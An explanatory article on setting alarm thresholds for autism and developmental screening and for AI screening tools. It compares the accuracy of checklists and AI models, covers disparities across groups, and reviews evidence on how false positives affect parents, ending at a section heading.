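# Setting AI alarm thresholds when false positives harm the people being told

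## What is an alarm threshold, and why look at developmental screening?

An alarm threshold is the score at or above which a test or an AI system issues a warning. Paediatricians' questionnaires have one, and so does software that looks for tumours in scans. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms but increases the number of real problems missed. Choosing a threshold is harder when the warning itself can hurt the person who receives it, as in developmental screening, the routine testing of young children for delays and for conditions such as autism. Screening warnings go to parents and are often wrong, and researchers have begun to measure how they affect families.

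In an invented example using a real questionnaire, the parents of a 20-month-old boy answer twenty yes-or-no questions at a routine check-up about how he usually behaves. Three of their answers each add a point to his score: he does not point at things just to show them something interesting, he does not bring them things to look at, and he does not respond to his name. Three points are enough for a follow-up, so a nurse phones to go through those answers again. The boy does look up at his name when he is not busy with a toy, so the nurse removes that point. The remaining two are still enough for the parents to be told that their son has an increased likelihood of autism and needs a full assessment. Months later a specialist examines him and finds neither autism nor any developmental delay.

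The result depended on a single answer. Under the form's instructions, parents should answer no if they have seen a behaviour only a few times. If these parents had counted the beetle he once held up for them to see, he would have scored two, nobody would have phoned, and he would have had the questionnaire again after his second birthday.

*Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised, with Follow-Up* (Robins, Fein and Barton, 2009) sets out the questions and scoring for M-CHAT-R/F, a checklist for toddlers between 16 and 30 months. A score of 0 to 2 requires no follow-up for the time being. A score of 3 to 7 leads to an interview in which a clinician goes back over the worrying answers and asks for examples, and the child screens positive if two or more of those answers are confirmed. At 8 or above, the clinician may skip the interview and refer the child immediately. The authors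 designed the checklist to catch as many autistic children as possible, and they warn users that this leads to a high false positive rate, which the interview reduces but does not eliminate.

Some clinics skip the second step. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026), in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway*, cite a large American health system whose clinicians routinely skipped the interview. *Confidence of Pediatric Primary Care Clinicians in Autism Screener Score* explains that without the interview, a score of 3 or more counts as positive. A child can then screen positive on three answers that a short conversation would have cleared up.

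### From a score to a flag

The checklist score is a simple sum. An AI model's developers train it on examples from people whose diagnosis they already know. The model then computes a number from a new video, voice recording or medical record. This number is often between 0 and 1, and it may look like a probability without being a reliable one. In both cases, a family can't interpret the score alone, so somebody has to choose the value at which it becomes a flag, a message that the child may have a condition and needs a further look.

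Suppose a group of clinics screens 10,000 toddlers, of whom 300 have the condition. The test flags 90% of the children who have it and 20% of those who don't.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 (correct flags) | 1,940 (false positives) | 2,210 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 7,760 (correctly left alone) | 7,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

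The 90% is the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition it flags. The 80% is its specificity, the share of people without the condition it does not flag. The 30 children who have the condition but are not flagged are false negatives. The 1,940 who are flagged without having the condition are false positives, or false alarms.

Parents who receive a flag want to know how likely their child is to have the condition, and neither percentage measures this. They need the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here the PPV is 270 out of 2,210, or about 12%, so roughly seven in every eight flagged families have received a false alarm.

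The PPV in the table is low because of the base rate, the share of the tested group who have the condition, and not because the test is unusually poor. *Psychometric characteristics of the Mini-TEA scale*, a trial of another autism questionnaire on 279 children, reports almost the same pair of figures at one of its possible cut-offs, 90% and 82%. At a base rate of 3%, there are more than thirty toddlers without the condition for each one who has it, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are cases to find. In Scientific American's *How to Understand Your Child's Screenings for Autism and Other Conditions*, the psychologist Chris Sheldrick imagines a general screen for developmental and behavioural problems, which about one child in three has. Its PPV is 54%. For a condition with a base rate of 2.8%, his figure for autism, the same screen has a PPV of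 about 8%.

PPV is also an average over everyone flagged, so it overstates the chance that a child who scores close to the threshold has a condition. In Sheldrick's example, the threshold is 6 and the average PPV is 54%, but only 48% of children who score exactly 6 have a condition. Their parents hear the same word, "positive", as the parents of a child who scored 9 or 10. *Is a Positive Developmental-Behavioral Screening Score Sufficient to Justify Referral?* (2017) argues that developmental screens often have low PPVs, and that even these overstate the chance of a condition for many of the children who screen positive.

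A false positive is a flag on a child who lacks the condition the test looks for. That child may, however, have a different condition. *Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014) covered 16,071 toddlers in and around Atlanta and in Connecticut. Of the children who were still positive after the interview, 47.5% turned out to be autistic, and 94.6% had some developmental delay or concern. By that count, about nine in ten of the children falsely flagged for autism had some other difficulty, though "concern" is a broad word. The invented boy, who has no difficulty at all, would be in a small minority of the children who fail both stages.

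### Moving the threshold, or improving the test

With a given test, the only way to miss fewer children is to flag more of them, and some of the extra flags will be wrong. Sheldrick's example has 213 children with a condition and 477 without. At a threshold of 6, the screen misses 26% of the first group and wrongly flags 28% of the second. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts the misses to 4% and raises the false alarms to 50%. This adds a little over two false alarms for each extra child found, which many people would accept. But the ratio also depends on how common the condition is. If only 3% of the children had it, and the scores within each group were spread in the same way, the same change would add about 32 false alarms for each extra child found.

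Lowering a threshold sometimes adds false positives without finding any more cases. In the Mini-TEA trial, lowering the cut-off from 9 to 7 identified no additional autistic children and reduced specificity from 62% to 51%.

Only a test that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors at once. The usual measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the condition gets a more worrying score than a randomly chosen child without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC covers every possible threshold, so choosing a different one doesn't change it.

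In *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond*, Gangi, Parikh and colleagues (2026) followed 1,641 children, nearly all from California, whose parents completed up to three screening tools at five ages between 6 and 24 months. As an experiment, they gave the M-CHAT-R, the twenty questions without the interview, to parents of infants far younger than those it was designed for, and kept the usual cut-off of 3. It flagged between 89% and 99% of the infants who later proved autistic, but also at least two thirds of the others, which is unsurprising because the questions cover walking and pretend play. At the same ages, a video-based tool raised few false alarms but missed at least three quarters of the autistic children. No tool had an AUC above 0.65 in the first year, and changing the threshold would not have made any of them accurate. Accuracy was better at 18 and 24 months, when the M-CHAT-R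 and a second questionnaire, the Infant-Toddler Checklist, each had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.79 alone, and the two combined had an AUC of at least 0.80.

Adding tests does not automatically help, because the rule for combining them is also a threshold. In the same project, a child counted as positive after crossing the cut-off on any tool at any age. The researchers chose this broad rule to find cases that ordinary screening misses, and *Psychological Impact of Autism Screening on Caregivers* (Aishworiya, Gangi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52.6% of the children counted as positive. The M-CHAT-R/F interview, by contrast, gathers new information only about children who have already scored 3 or more on the questionnaire, so it can withdraw false alarms but cannot recover a child whom the questionnaire missed.

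### Screening, surveillance and diagnosis

A positive screen is easy to mistake for a diagnosis. Kurmashev and Karaieva distinguish between surveillance, screening and diagnosis, which families tend to experience as one process. In surveillance, a doctor or nurse observes the child at every visit, asks the parents whether anything worries them, and follows the child's development over time. The clinician relies on judgement rather than a fixed cut-off. In screening, the parents of all children of a certain age answer a standard set of questions, whether or not they are worried. American paediatric guidance calls for general developmental screening at 9, 18 and 30 months and for autism screening at 18 and 24 months. Diagnosis takes a full assessment, in which specialists review the child's history, observe how the child communicates and behaves, and consider what else might explain what they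 find.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidance, advises against using a screening tool either to confirm autism or to rule it out. Robins and colleagues similarly say of their own checklist that if a parent or clinician is concerned about autism, the child should be evaluated whatever the score. The threshold therefore affects only one route to a specialist, though it is probably the one that matters for parents who had noticed nothing.

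### Who pays for a false alarm

Many alarms go to professionals. When software flags a harmless bank payment, a fraud analyst loses a few minutes and the customer may never know. Too many such alarms are a nuisance, and people start to ignore them, but the loss is working time, which an employer can measure. Developmental flags take up working time too. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a Brazilian study in which 91% of nursing staff said that adding the M-CHAT, an earlier version of the checklist, to routine care overloaded them, and a British study in which each child's assessment took 11.5 hours of professional time. At that rate, assessing the 1,940 false alarms in the table would take about 22,000 hours.

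The rest of the burden falls on the family, who came for a check-up and did not seek a test because of a symptom. Unlike the analyst, they cannot settle the question by looking again. In the British study, the mean time to diagnosis was 375 days, and an American study found an average of 26.9 months between a child's first developmental screening and an autism diagnosis. Neither figure is exactly the wait after a false alarm, because both periods end with a diagnosis rather than an all-clear, and the American one is counted from the first screening whatever its result. But they do show that a family can live with a flag for many months.

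The screening questions themselves may also change how parents see their child. For *Understanding How Parents Make Meaning of Their Child's Behaviors During Screening*, Mackie, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) repeatedly interviewed parents from 19 families as their children went through a multi-stage screening programme. They treat screening as a "framing event" that can turn a habit the parents had thought nothing of into a possible symptom. Some parents became alert to signs of autism during the process. The study is weak evidence about false alarms, because all the children were already receiving early intervention services and 13 of the 19 were found to be autistic. Still, parents may go on watching a child differently after a false alarm, whereas a bank payment is not changed by an analyst's false alarm.

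When the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that assesses screening programmes, reviewed autism screening in 2016, it found no study with data on harms. Aishworiya and colleagues have since asked 1,272 caregivers what they felt during screening, how strongly and for how long. These families had a relatively gentle experience. Those with a positive screen got an email that explained that in many cases the evaluation finds no concerns, and they were offered an assessment by video. The same threshold might do more harm at a clinic with a year's waiting list.

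People choosing a cut-off seldom consider harms of this kind. The 2014 validation study used receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, to settle the M-CHAT-R/F's scoring. These curves don't account for what a wrong flag does to a family unless somebody adds that separately. According to the 2017 review of developmental screening scores, those who recommend thresholds seldom set them so that the benefits of a referral at least match its downsides.

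## How often do developmental screens and AI tools flag the wrong child?

In ordinary clinics, the M-CHAT autism checklist misses most autistic toddlers, and most of the toddlers it flags are not autistic. *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* (Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues, 2019) followed 25,999 children who had check-ups between 16 and 26 months at clinics run by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The clinics had built an older, 23-question version of the checklist into their electronic records, and 91% of the children were screened at least once. The researchers later searched the children's medical records, up to ages 4 to 8, for autism diagnoses and found them for 2.2%. The checklist had flagged only 38.8% of those children, and only 14.6% of the children it flagged had a diagnosis (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

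Schenkman (2019), in *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism*, reports that 454 of the 20,375 children with later records were autistic. Given the percentages, the screen found about 176 of them, missed about 278, and wrongly flagged roughly 1,030 other children.

Carbone and colleagues (2020) found similar results in the Utah health system where clinicians routinely skipped the follow-up interview. Of 36,233 toddlers seen at 20 clinics, 73% were screened and 1.4% were later diagnosed with autism. Sensitivity was 33.1% and PPV was 17.8%. Physician's Weekly gives the specificity as 97.8%.

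Studies of the newer 20-question version, the M-CHAT-R, report far better sensitivity. Aishworiya and colleagues quote a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found a sensitivity of 83% (margin of error 77% to 88%) and a specificity of 94% (89% to 97%). But according to Gangi and colleagues, sensitivity in individual studies has ranged from 22% to 100%, and specificity from 27% to 100%. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a 2026 review by Tsen and colleagues, covering six comparative studies and 12,633 children, which also found very inconsistent sensitivity and a persistently low PPV.

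False-positive rates in routine care and research are closer than the PPVs suggest. An American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summary of the Philadelphia study gives the checklist's specificity as 94.9%, slightly better than the research average. If the checklist had matched the research averages for sensitivity and specificity in Philadelphia, its PPV would have been about 24%, so about three in four flags would still have been wrong. Routine care and research differ mainly in how many autistic children the checklist missed.

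### Why the research figures are better

Researchers can only count missed children if they follow up the children who screened negative. Most studies assessed only those who screened positive, which is cheaper but leaves many misses undiscovered. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 accuracy studies, 18 of them on versions of the M-CHAT, and this incomplete follow-up was one of the studies' main weaknesses. The Philadelphia and Utah teams used medical records to follow both the children who screened positive and those who screened negative.

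The Philadelphia study also followed children for longer. If a girl shows few signs at 18 months and is diagnosed at six, the study counts her as a miss, but one that assessed her at two might have recorded a correct negative. Age at screening also matters. The Hospitalist (2019) reports that the checklist flagged 49% of the autistic children screened at 21 to 26 months, but only 35% of those screened at 16 to 20 months.

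*Identifying Autism Spectrum Disorder in Real-World Health Care Settings*, by Wallis and Guthrie, notes that in research studies, assistants help with the screening, staff follow the protocol strictly, and families quickly get a free diagnostic assessment. The interview is often the first step that busy clinics drop. Nearly 60% of the Philadelphia toddlers who should have had one did not. Among those who did, about 95% were cleared, 782 children in all, so most of the children still flagged had never had the interview.

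*Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, a study of 11,190 children at routine visits, shows the effect of doing every interview. The questionnaire alone flagged 459 children, of whom 33 were diagnosed with autism, a PPV of 7%. Trained primary care staff then did the interviews, after which 105 children were still positive, including all 33 who were diagnosed. The PPV rose to 31%, and 354 families avoided a flag without any known case being missed.

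Only 2.7% of the children in the Utah study screened positive, although an earlier validation study implied that 7.4% would without the interview. Carbone and colleagues suggest that doctors may have asked their own follow-up questions without recording a formal interview, or that staff added up the paper forms wrongly. Either could have reduced the number of false alarms, and possibly the number of autistic children found. A clinic's threshold in practice can therefore differ from the one printed on the form.

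One bias in the other direction makes routine screening look worse than it is. If a flagged child never sees a specialist, the records may contain no diagnosis, and the flag counts as false even if the child is autistic. This could be common. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a large primary care study in which only 40.2% of children who screened positive received even one of the recommended referrals. Following the children to at least age 4 allows more time for them to be diagnosed another way, but some autistic children will still have no diagnosis on record.

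Finally, PPV depends on which children are screened. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* followed children who had been born very early, unusually small or seriously ill. Specificity was 91.2%, worse than in Philadelphia, yet the PPV was 31.4%, about twice as high. The PPV was higher mainly because around 6% of these children were autistic, though sensitivity was also better, at 62.4%. A PPV from a high-risk clinic is therefore of little use to the parents of an average toddler.

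### Do other screens do better?

Like the M-CHAT, the Infant Toddler Checklist, a 24-item questionnaire about communication, has shown low sensitivity in routine care. *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* (Borkhoff, Imsirovic and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,460 children in Toronto who were at average risk of delay. The study's outcome was a long specialist consultation for a complex condition such as autism, rather than a diagnosis, and 38 children had such a consultation over an average of six and a half years. The questionnaire flagged 160 children, including 15 of the 38, which gives a sensitivity of 39.5%, a specificity of 89.8% and a PPV of 9.4%.

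With only 38 cases, the true sensitivity could lie anywhere between 24% and 57%. But the design has an advantage over the American studies because neither the parents nor the doctors knew the result, so a flag could not lead to the assessment that later confirmed it. That could happen in Philadelphia and Utah, and it makes a screen look better at finding cases.

Screening is even harder in younger infants. Gangi and colleagues assessed children who screened positive on any tool and about a tenth of those who screened negative on all of them, then surveyed the remaining families. At 6 months, the Infant-Toddler Checklist missed 35 of 74 autistic infants and wrongly flagged 385 others, so parents would have had little reason to trust a flag.

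An Australian programme has reported much better figures with a method called SACS-R, in which health workers look for particular social behaviours at routine visits instead of relying on parents' answers. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that, in 13,511 children, the method had a sensitivity of 61.5%, a specificity of 99.6% and a PPV of 82.6% between 12 and 24 months. Adding a check at 42 months raised the estimated sensitivity to 96.1%, but families who get an answer only then have waited until well after toddlerhood. These are the best figures for any screen described here, and they suggest that early detection is possible without frequent false alarms, though clinics with less time and training may not be able to match them.

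Adding an autism questionnaire to general developmental checks may achieve little. In the complete analysis of 165 children from a separate Australian cohort in a multicultural area, sensitivity and specificity ranged from 51% to 87% across combinations of tools. Adding the M-CHAT-R/F autism questionnaire to staged developmental checks brought no significant improvement.

### AI tools at the thresholds their developers report

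SenseToKnow is a tablet app that plays short films to a toddler while the camera records the child's gaze, facial expressions and head movements. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon and colleagues tested it on 475 toddlers, 49 of them autistic. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 80.8%. The positive predictive value was about 41%, and rose to about 63% when they combined the app with the parents' questionnaire.

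Those PPVs are higher than a typical clinic should expect, because about one child in ten in the study was autistic. The specificity also compares autistic toddlers only with typically developing ones and leaves out the 98 with language or other developmental delays. These children are probably the easiest to mistake for autistic, so the false alarm rate may well be higher in practice. With only 49 autistic children in the study, one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by two percentage points.

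Other developers use information that health services already hold. Patel, Jerskey and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, describe a model that combines demographic details with records of developmental milestones. In data on 1.18 million children, it identified 45.1% of those who were autistic at a specificity of 95%, which means it wrongly flagged one in twenty of those who were not. Patel and colleagues misinterpret the specificity as meaning that most children the model clears are not autistic.

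Dick, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-based deep learning ensemble framework predicts autism spectrum disorder*, trained a model on pregnancy, birth, newborn screening and hospital records from 707,274 mothers and children in Ontario. Of the children, 1.55% had an autism diagnosis. The researchers chose the version of the model with the highest sensitivity. On children it had not been trained on, it had a sensitivity of 70.9%, a specificity of 56.9% and a PPV of 2.4%, so a flagged child was only about one and a half times as likely to have a diagnosis as a child picked at random.

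*Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* (Wang, Luo and Wen, 2026) pooled 26 studies of AI tools and found an average sensitivity of 90.8% and specificity of 86.8%. Some of the studies drew on the same collections of patients, and removing the overlap lowered average sensitivity to 87.0% and specificity to 84.1%.

The table applies each tool's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 children, of whom 30 are autistic. It assumes both rates would stay the same in this group, which favors some of the tools. The PPVs differ from those in the original studies because the base rate is different.

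| Tool | Autistic children found, out of 30 | False alarms, out of 970 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT with follow-up, Philadelphia | 12 | 49 | 19% |
| M-CHAT, Utah | 10 | 21 | 32% |
| M-CHAT-R, research average | 25 | 58 | 30% |
| SACS-R, Australia | 18 | 4 | 83% |
| SenseToKnow | 26 | 186 | 12% |
| Milestone model | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Ontario records model | 21 | 418 | 5% |
| AI studies, average without overlap | 26 | 154 | 14% |

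SenseToKnow finds about 13 more autistic children than the milestone model but raises about 138 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra child found. These figures don't show which tool is better, because each could be run at a different threshold. The milestone model does slightly better than the M-CHAT did in Philadelphia, with about the same number of false alarms, and doesn't need a separate autism questionnaire.

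I find it hard to agree with Dick and colleagues that the Ontario model is a promising candidate for screening whole populations, at least at this threshold, because it would flag about 44% of all children. They also report a stricter threshold that finds half the autistic children, at a specificity of 73.5%. Per 1,000 children, that means 15 found and 257 false alarms. The more sensitive threshold finds about six more autistic children but adds 161 false alarms.

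The numbers in the table also differ in reliability. The milestone and Ontario models were tested on very large populations, whereas many of the studies pooled by Wang and colleagues used small or enriched samples (enriched samples have a much larger share of autistic children than the population does). In one study, 612 of the 627 participants were autistic, so specificity was calculated from only 15 people, and a single wrong flag would change it by nearly seven percentage points. Another study compared 136 autistic children with 136 typically developing ones. Telling those groups apart is easier than picking out autistic toddlers in a waiting room that also contains late talkers and children with other delays.

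When a study had several models and no designated main one, Wang and colleagues used the best performer, which tends to inflate the average. Few of the tools had been tested on data from an entirely separate population. All the tools in the table give every child a yes or a no, unlike Canvas Dx, a diagnostic aid that can return an indeterminate result.

### What counts as a false positive?

Many children wrongly flagged for autism have some other difficulty. Schenkman reports that 72% of the Philadelphia children who screened positive had some developmental problem. Excluding the autistic children leaves the false positives, about two thirds of whom had another problem, compared with about nine in ten in the 2014 validation study. The difference may be due partly to the interview, which removes many children with no difficulties, and partly to how each study defined a problem.

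A test's PPV depends on which outcome it is measured against. In Toronto, 9.4% of the flagged children had the long neurodevelopmental consultation. But 21.9% had another kind of extended or specialised paediatric appointment, compared with 10.0% of the children who were not flagged. Counting those appointments as the outcome would more than double the questionnaire's PPV.

Even a diagnosis can be an unreliable standard for judging a model's accuracy. Dick and colleagues identified autistic children by applying a set of rules to billing and hospital records. In an earlier check, those rules identified only 50% of autistic children, and only 56.6% of the children labelled autistic were autistic. Some of the model's apparent false alarms may therefore be autistic children missing from the records' diagnoses, and some children it seemed to flag correctly may not be autistic. These labels are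 too unreliable to calculate exactly how often the model is wrong about a child.

The best-known defence of false positives is Frances Glascoe's *Are Overreferrals on Developmental Screening Tests Really a Problem?* (2001). Glascoe gave 512 children both screening tests and fuller assessments, then compared those who had been over-referred, meaning flagged without having a diagnosable disability, with those who had correctly passed. The over-referred children scored lower on average on measures of intelligence, language and school achievement, and had more social risk factors, such as parents with little education. Glascoe concluded that further testing was not wasted on them, because as a group they were at risk and might benefit from help.

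This is good evidence that a false flag often carries some information. Diagnosis also depends on a threshold, and a child who falls just short of it may have much the same difficulties as one who just qualifies. The family might benefit from hearing that their child does not have the condition but could use some help with language.

The comparison is weaker evidence that false flags do no harm. If a screen's scores rise with ability, the children who fail it will have lower average ability than those who pass, even after everyone with a disability is excluded, so any working screen would produce some of the difference. Some of the over-referred children may also have been doing perfectly well despite their group's lower average. If poverty or an unfamiliar language lowered scores on both the screen and the fuller tests, the agreement between them would partly reflect a shared bias. The comparison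 also did not measure whether referral improved these children's lives or how their parents took the news.

It also matters what the flag was for. A general developmental screen that flags a child who is slow to talk has found something close to what it is meant to detect. An autism screen that flags the same child leads the parents to think about autism, possibly for months, when the child needed a hearing test or speech therapy. The two errors may look alike to a clinic planning its services, but they are probably quite different for the parents, and a PPV for "any developmental concern" doesn't show that difference.

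### Who gets the false alarms?

In Philadelphia, the checklist's false alarm rate varied by race and income. The Hospitalist reports a specificity of 98% for white children, 92% for Black children and 90% for Asian children, so the checklist wrongly flagged about 2%, 8% and 10% of the children in each group who were not autistic. PPV was 24%, 12% and 11% respectively. Specificity was 97% in higher-income families and 92% in lower-income ones.

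Language may be part of the reason. CHOP, the hospital that ran the study, says that children from non-English-speaking homes were more likely to go unscreened, and more likely to get a false positive when they were screened. Parents may misunderstand a question about whether a child points at things "to show interest", and the interview that could correct the misunderstanding often didn't take place.

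Unequal access to diagnosis could also create a false difference. Black and Hispanic children in the United States tend to get an autism diagnosis years later than white children, so some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right. But this can't account for the whole gap, because the false alarm rates of Black and white children differ by six percentage points, which is more than the share of children in the study who had autism.

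The pattern varies between studies. In Utah, sensitivity was higher in non-white children than in white children, and PPV was higher in poorer families than in richer ones, the reverse of Philadelphia. In research where toddlers got the follow-up interview, PPV was about the same for Black and white children (44% and 43%). I therefore suspect that much of the Philadelphia gap comes from how clinics use the checklist, though differences between the families who took part could also explain it.

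In the Toronto study, Borkhoff and colleagues included only parents who could communicate in English, yet the questionnaire flagged about 17% of children whose mothers were of non-European ethnicity and 8% of those with mothers of European ethnicity. It flagged 30% of children in families earning under 40,000 Canadian dollars a year, compared with 7.5% in families earning 150,000 or more. Some of these children may have had real delays but never saw a specialist. Still, only 15 of the 160 flagged children had the consultation that the study used to count a flag as correct, so poorer families almost certainly received a disproportionate share of the flags counted as false.

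In Philadelphia, the PPV was 7.7% for girls and about 20% for boys, so roughly twelve in every thirteen flagged girls had no autism diagnosis. A lower base rate among girls would produce a lower PPV even if the checklist worked equally well for both sexes. But if doctors overlook autism in girls, some of those flags were correct, and an AI model trained on the same doctors' diagnoses will learn to miss it too. Dick and colleagues warn that their own model may wrongly clear autistic girls, because 77% of the autistic children in their data were boys.

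## How do parents react to a flag that turns out to be wrong?

When only about one flag in seven is right, as in Philadelphia, the harm from screening depends largely on how the other six families react. Most parents remember little distress or none. The main evidence is a survey of 1,272 caregivers by Aishworiya and colleagues, the first study to measure how many parents felt bad and for how long. The rest comes from interviews with small groups of families and from studies of screening for other conditions.

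About a third of the caregivers (34.7%) remembered at least one negative feeling. Worry was the most common, at 21.3% of everyone surveyed, followed by confusion at 13.0%. Of the 441 people with a negative feeling, 56.9% said it lasted less than a day and 7.3% said it lasted a month or more. Nobody called it intense, 12.5% called it moderate, and 85.3% said it had not affected their daily functioning at all. Far more caregivers (86.2%) remembered a positive feeling, but the two most common choices were "curious" and "interested", which are weak evidence that screening helped them.

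Negative feelings varied a good deal with how things turned out for the child, and positive ones hardly at all.

| Outcome for the child | Caregivers | Any negative feeling | Any positive feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment found autism | 65 | 71% | 86% |
| Assessment found no autism | 597 | 37% | 87% |
| Screening only, no assessment | 610 | 28% | 85% |

The middle row includes all 560 families who had a false alarm, plus 37 from the sample of screen-negative children whom the researchers also assessed. The survey's results don't include severity or duration for each row, but only 32 caregivers in the whole survey had negative feelings for a month or more. Even if all 32 had received a false alarm, they would be fewer than 6% of the families who did, or about 10% if we also count the 26 people who couldn't remember the duration.

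In the bottom row, 28% of caregivers had negative feelings even though 93% of the children had never reached a cut-off, so some of the discomfort comes from screening itself. The share with negative feelings was about nine percentage points higher in the middle row. Among the 1,940 false alarms in the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, that difference would mean about 175 more parents with negative feelings, which would probably be mild for most of them. But there are good reasons not to treat that number as the harm caused by false alarms.

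### What the survey measured

The survey asked caregivers how they had felt while completing the questionnaires, not when they learned the result. They completed these when their children were 6 to 24 months old, but the researchers told families about a positive result only at 18 to 24 months. Most of the answers should therefore describe how caregivers felt before families learned of any flag.

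A questionnaire can worry a parent before anyone adds up the score. One of the mothers whom Mackie and colleagues interviewed was with her son all the time and they had their routine, so she hadn't noticed that he didn't point until she read a question about it on a form. Questions can also calm people. Another mother found that they helped her tell ordinary two-year-old behaviour from something more serious. In the survey, 13.1% of caregivers said that the questions had given them new concerns. The nine-point difference may therefore show mainly that parents who gave more worrying answers were more worried by them. Some caregivers probably included their reaction to the flag anyway, since it is hard to separate from their reaction to the questions, but nobody asked them about the day they heard about the flag or the weeks that followed.

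The caregivers also answered after learning what the assessment had found, when their children were 37 months old on average. A parent who has learned that her child isn't autistic may remember the episode as needless fuss, and a parent of an autistic child may believe she was worried before the diagnosis when her worry began with it. Such hindsight would lower the 37% and raise the 71%.

The way these families got the news is also relevant. The email reassured parents that many evaluations find no concerns and reminded them that the study was testing ways to identify developmental delays, "including delayed speech and autism spectrum disorder". It explained that the researchers invite a family for an evaluation if the child scores over a cut-off on any questionnaire at any age, but it didn't say outright that their child had done so. The parents had known since they enrolled that some families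 would get such an invitation, and the assessment was free.

The flags were also weak evidence of autism, since just over half the children in the project screened positive. About one in ten of the respondents' children who were both flagged and assessed turned out to be autistic. Many of the others must have crossed a single cut-off once, and their parents may have seen little in their behaviour to worry about. Where a clinic follows up a positive screen with an interview, fewer flags are this weak, and parents could easily take a wrong one harder.

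The respondents were well off and well educated, with about 87% of the mothers holding a college degree and 60% of the households earning more than $100,000 a year. Aishworiya and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it isn't clear that it made screening seem less upsetting than it is. Mothers with a degree were more likely to report a negative feeling than mothers without one (36.8% against 26.2%), so a more typical group might have reported fewer. However, families with less money may wait longer for an assessment or have to pay for it, and the study could not measure how that affects them because it assessed everyone for free.

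Aishworiya and colleagues conclude that the psychological harms of autism screening "are not substantial" and that their results support screening all children, though they also ask for studies that question parents at the time and in routine care. Their data support part of the conclusion. None of the 1,272 parents chose "intense", and some presumably would have if filling in these questionnaires often caused severe distress. This is useful because it applies to every family in a screening programme, including those who never get a flag. The survey is much weaker evidence about the effect of a flag, and it can't show whether screening is worthwhile overall, which also depends on what early detection does for autistic children.

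### Asking parents sooner

Researchers who measured parents' anxiety soon after a type 1 diabetes screening result have found much stronger reactions. The screening tests children's blood for autoantibodies, which can appear years before the disease. In a Turkish study, *Autoantibody screening in children who are first-degree relatives*, parents who learned that their child had the antibodies rated about 15 points higher than before on a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Scores fell among parents who got a negative result. The review *Psychosocial implications, acceptability and ethics of screening for paediatric type 1 diabetes* found four studies of antibody testing in which anxiety after screening rose significantly or exceeded the level that suggests a clinical problem.

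These parents had not received a false alarm. Their children really were at higher risk, and no second test could overturn the result, so their anxiety is probably an upper limit for parents who eventually get an all-clear. The studies are better evidence of how long anxiety lasts. According to *Screening for diabetes mellitus type 1 in the pediatric general population*, parents' anxiety in one programme had returned to its starting level after about six months. If worry about autism fades at a similar rate, a survey a year or more later will miss much of what parents went through, though they may accurately report that the worry passed.

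Nobody seems to have published equivalent measurements for false alarms about autism. An American team planned a similar study in a grant listed in the database Grantome. The team proposed to identify about 130 families with a false-positive autism screen, compare their stress and social support with those of families whose flag was correct, and interview some of them. The interviews have been published, but apparently not the comparison.

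### What parents said in interviews

For *Implications of Universal Autism Screening*, Eilenberg and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 parents whose children had screened positive but turned out not to be autistic. As Aishworiya and colleagues summarise the findings, parents were distressed while they waited for the assessment result, but felt that the benefits outweighed the distress. They had learned about autism, the flag had confirmed concerns they already had, and it had connected them to services. Even those who reported harm did not describe lasting damage to their well-being.

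This is the most direct evidence about false alarms, and it is fairly reassuring. But two of the three benefits depend on the child having some difficulty. A flag can only confirm a concern that a parent already has, and services are of little use to a child who is developing normally. In the invented example, the boy had no delay and his parents had noticed nothing, so their only benefit from months of waiting would have been learning something about autism. Interviews with 26 people can't show how many families are in that position.

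The interviews also left out families who never got an answer. *Family Experiences with the Autism Developmental Evaluation Process* (Kizildag, Eilenberg and colleagues, 2022) seems to use the same 26 interviews, and all the mothers it describes had completed a formal evaluation. Parents who gave up on the waiting list or couldn't face the appointment still have a flag that nobody has withdrawn. Screening may hurt these parents most, and a study of confirmed false positives can't include them.

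For *A Taxonomy of Reported Harms in Pediatric Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening* (2022), Petruccelli and colleagues interviewed 10 paediatricians, 51 early-intervention providers and 22 parents. They sorted the reported harms into seven kinds: physical, psychological, social, logistical or financial, lost opportunities, dropping out, and the worsening of existing inequalities. They found that parents, toddlers and providers all bear some of the harm. Parents become anxious, some withdraw from other people, and presumably they bear most of the cost and lost time. The toddler may lose the identity of a "typically developing" child, and strain between parent and child affects them both. Providers probably lose hours they could have spent on other children, which also harms those children.

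A survey that offers a list of feelings to tick would miss most of these harms. A father who stops taking his daughter to the playground because he dreads comparing her with other children might not call himself worried or upset, and a family that spends a week's wages on travel and time off work might report only confusion. Hickey, Broder-Fingert and colleagues (2019), in *Mis-Diagnosis, Overdiagnosis, and the Unintended Consequences of Prevention*, add stigma and unnecessary services to the ways a false positive can harm a family. The taxonomy, however, covers screening in general and doesn't count how often each harm occurs, so one parent's bad experience is enough to put a harm on the list.

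### What makes it worse or milder

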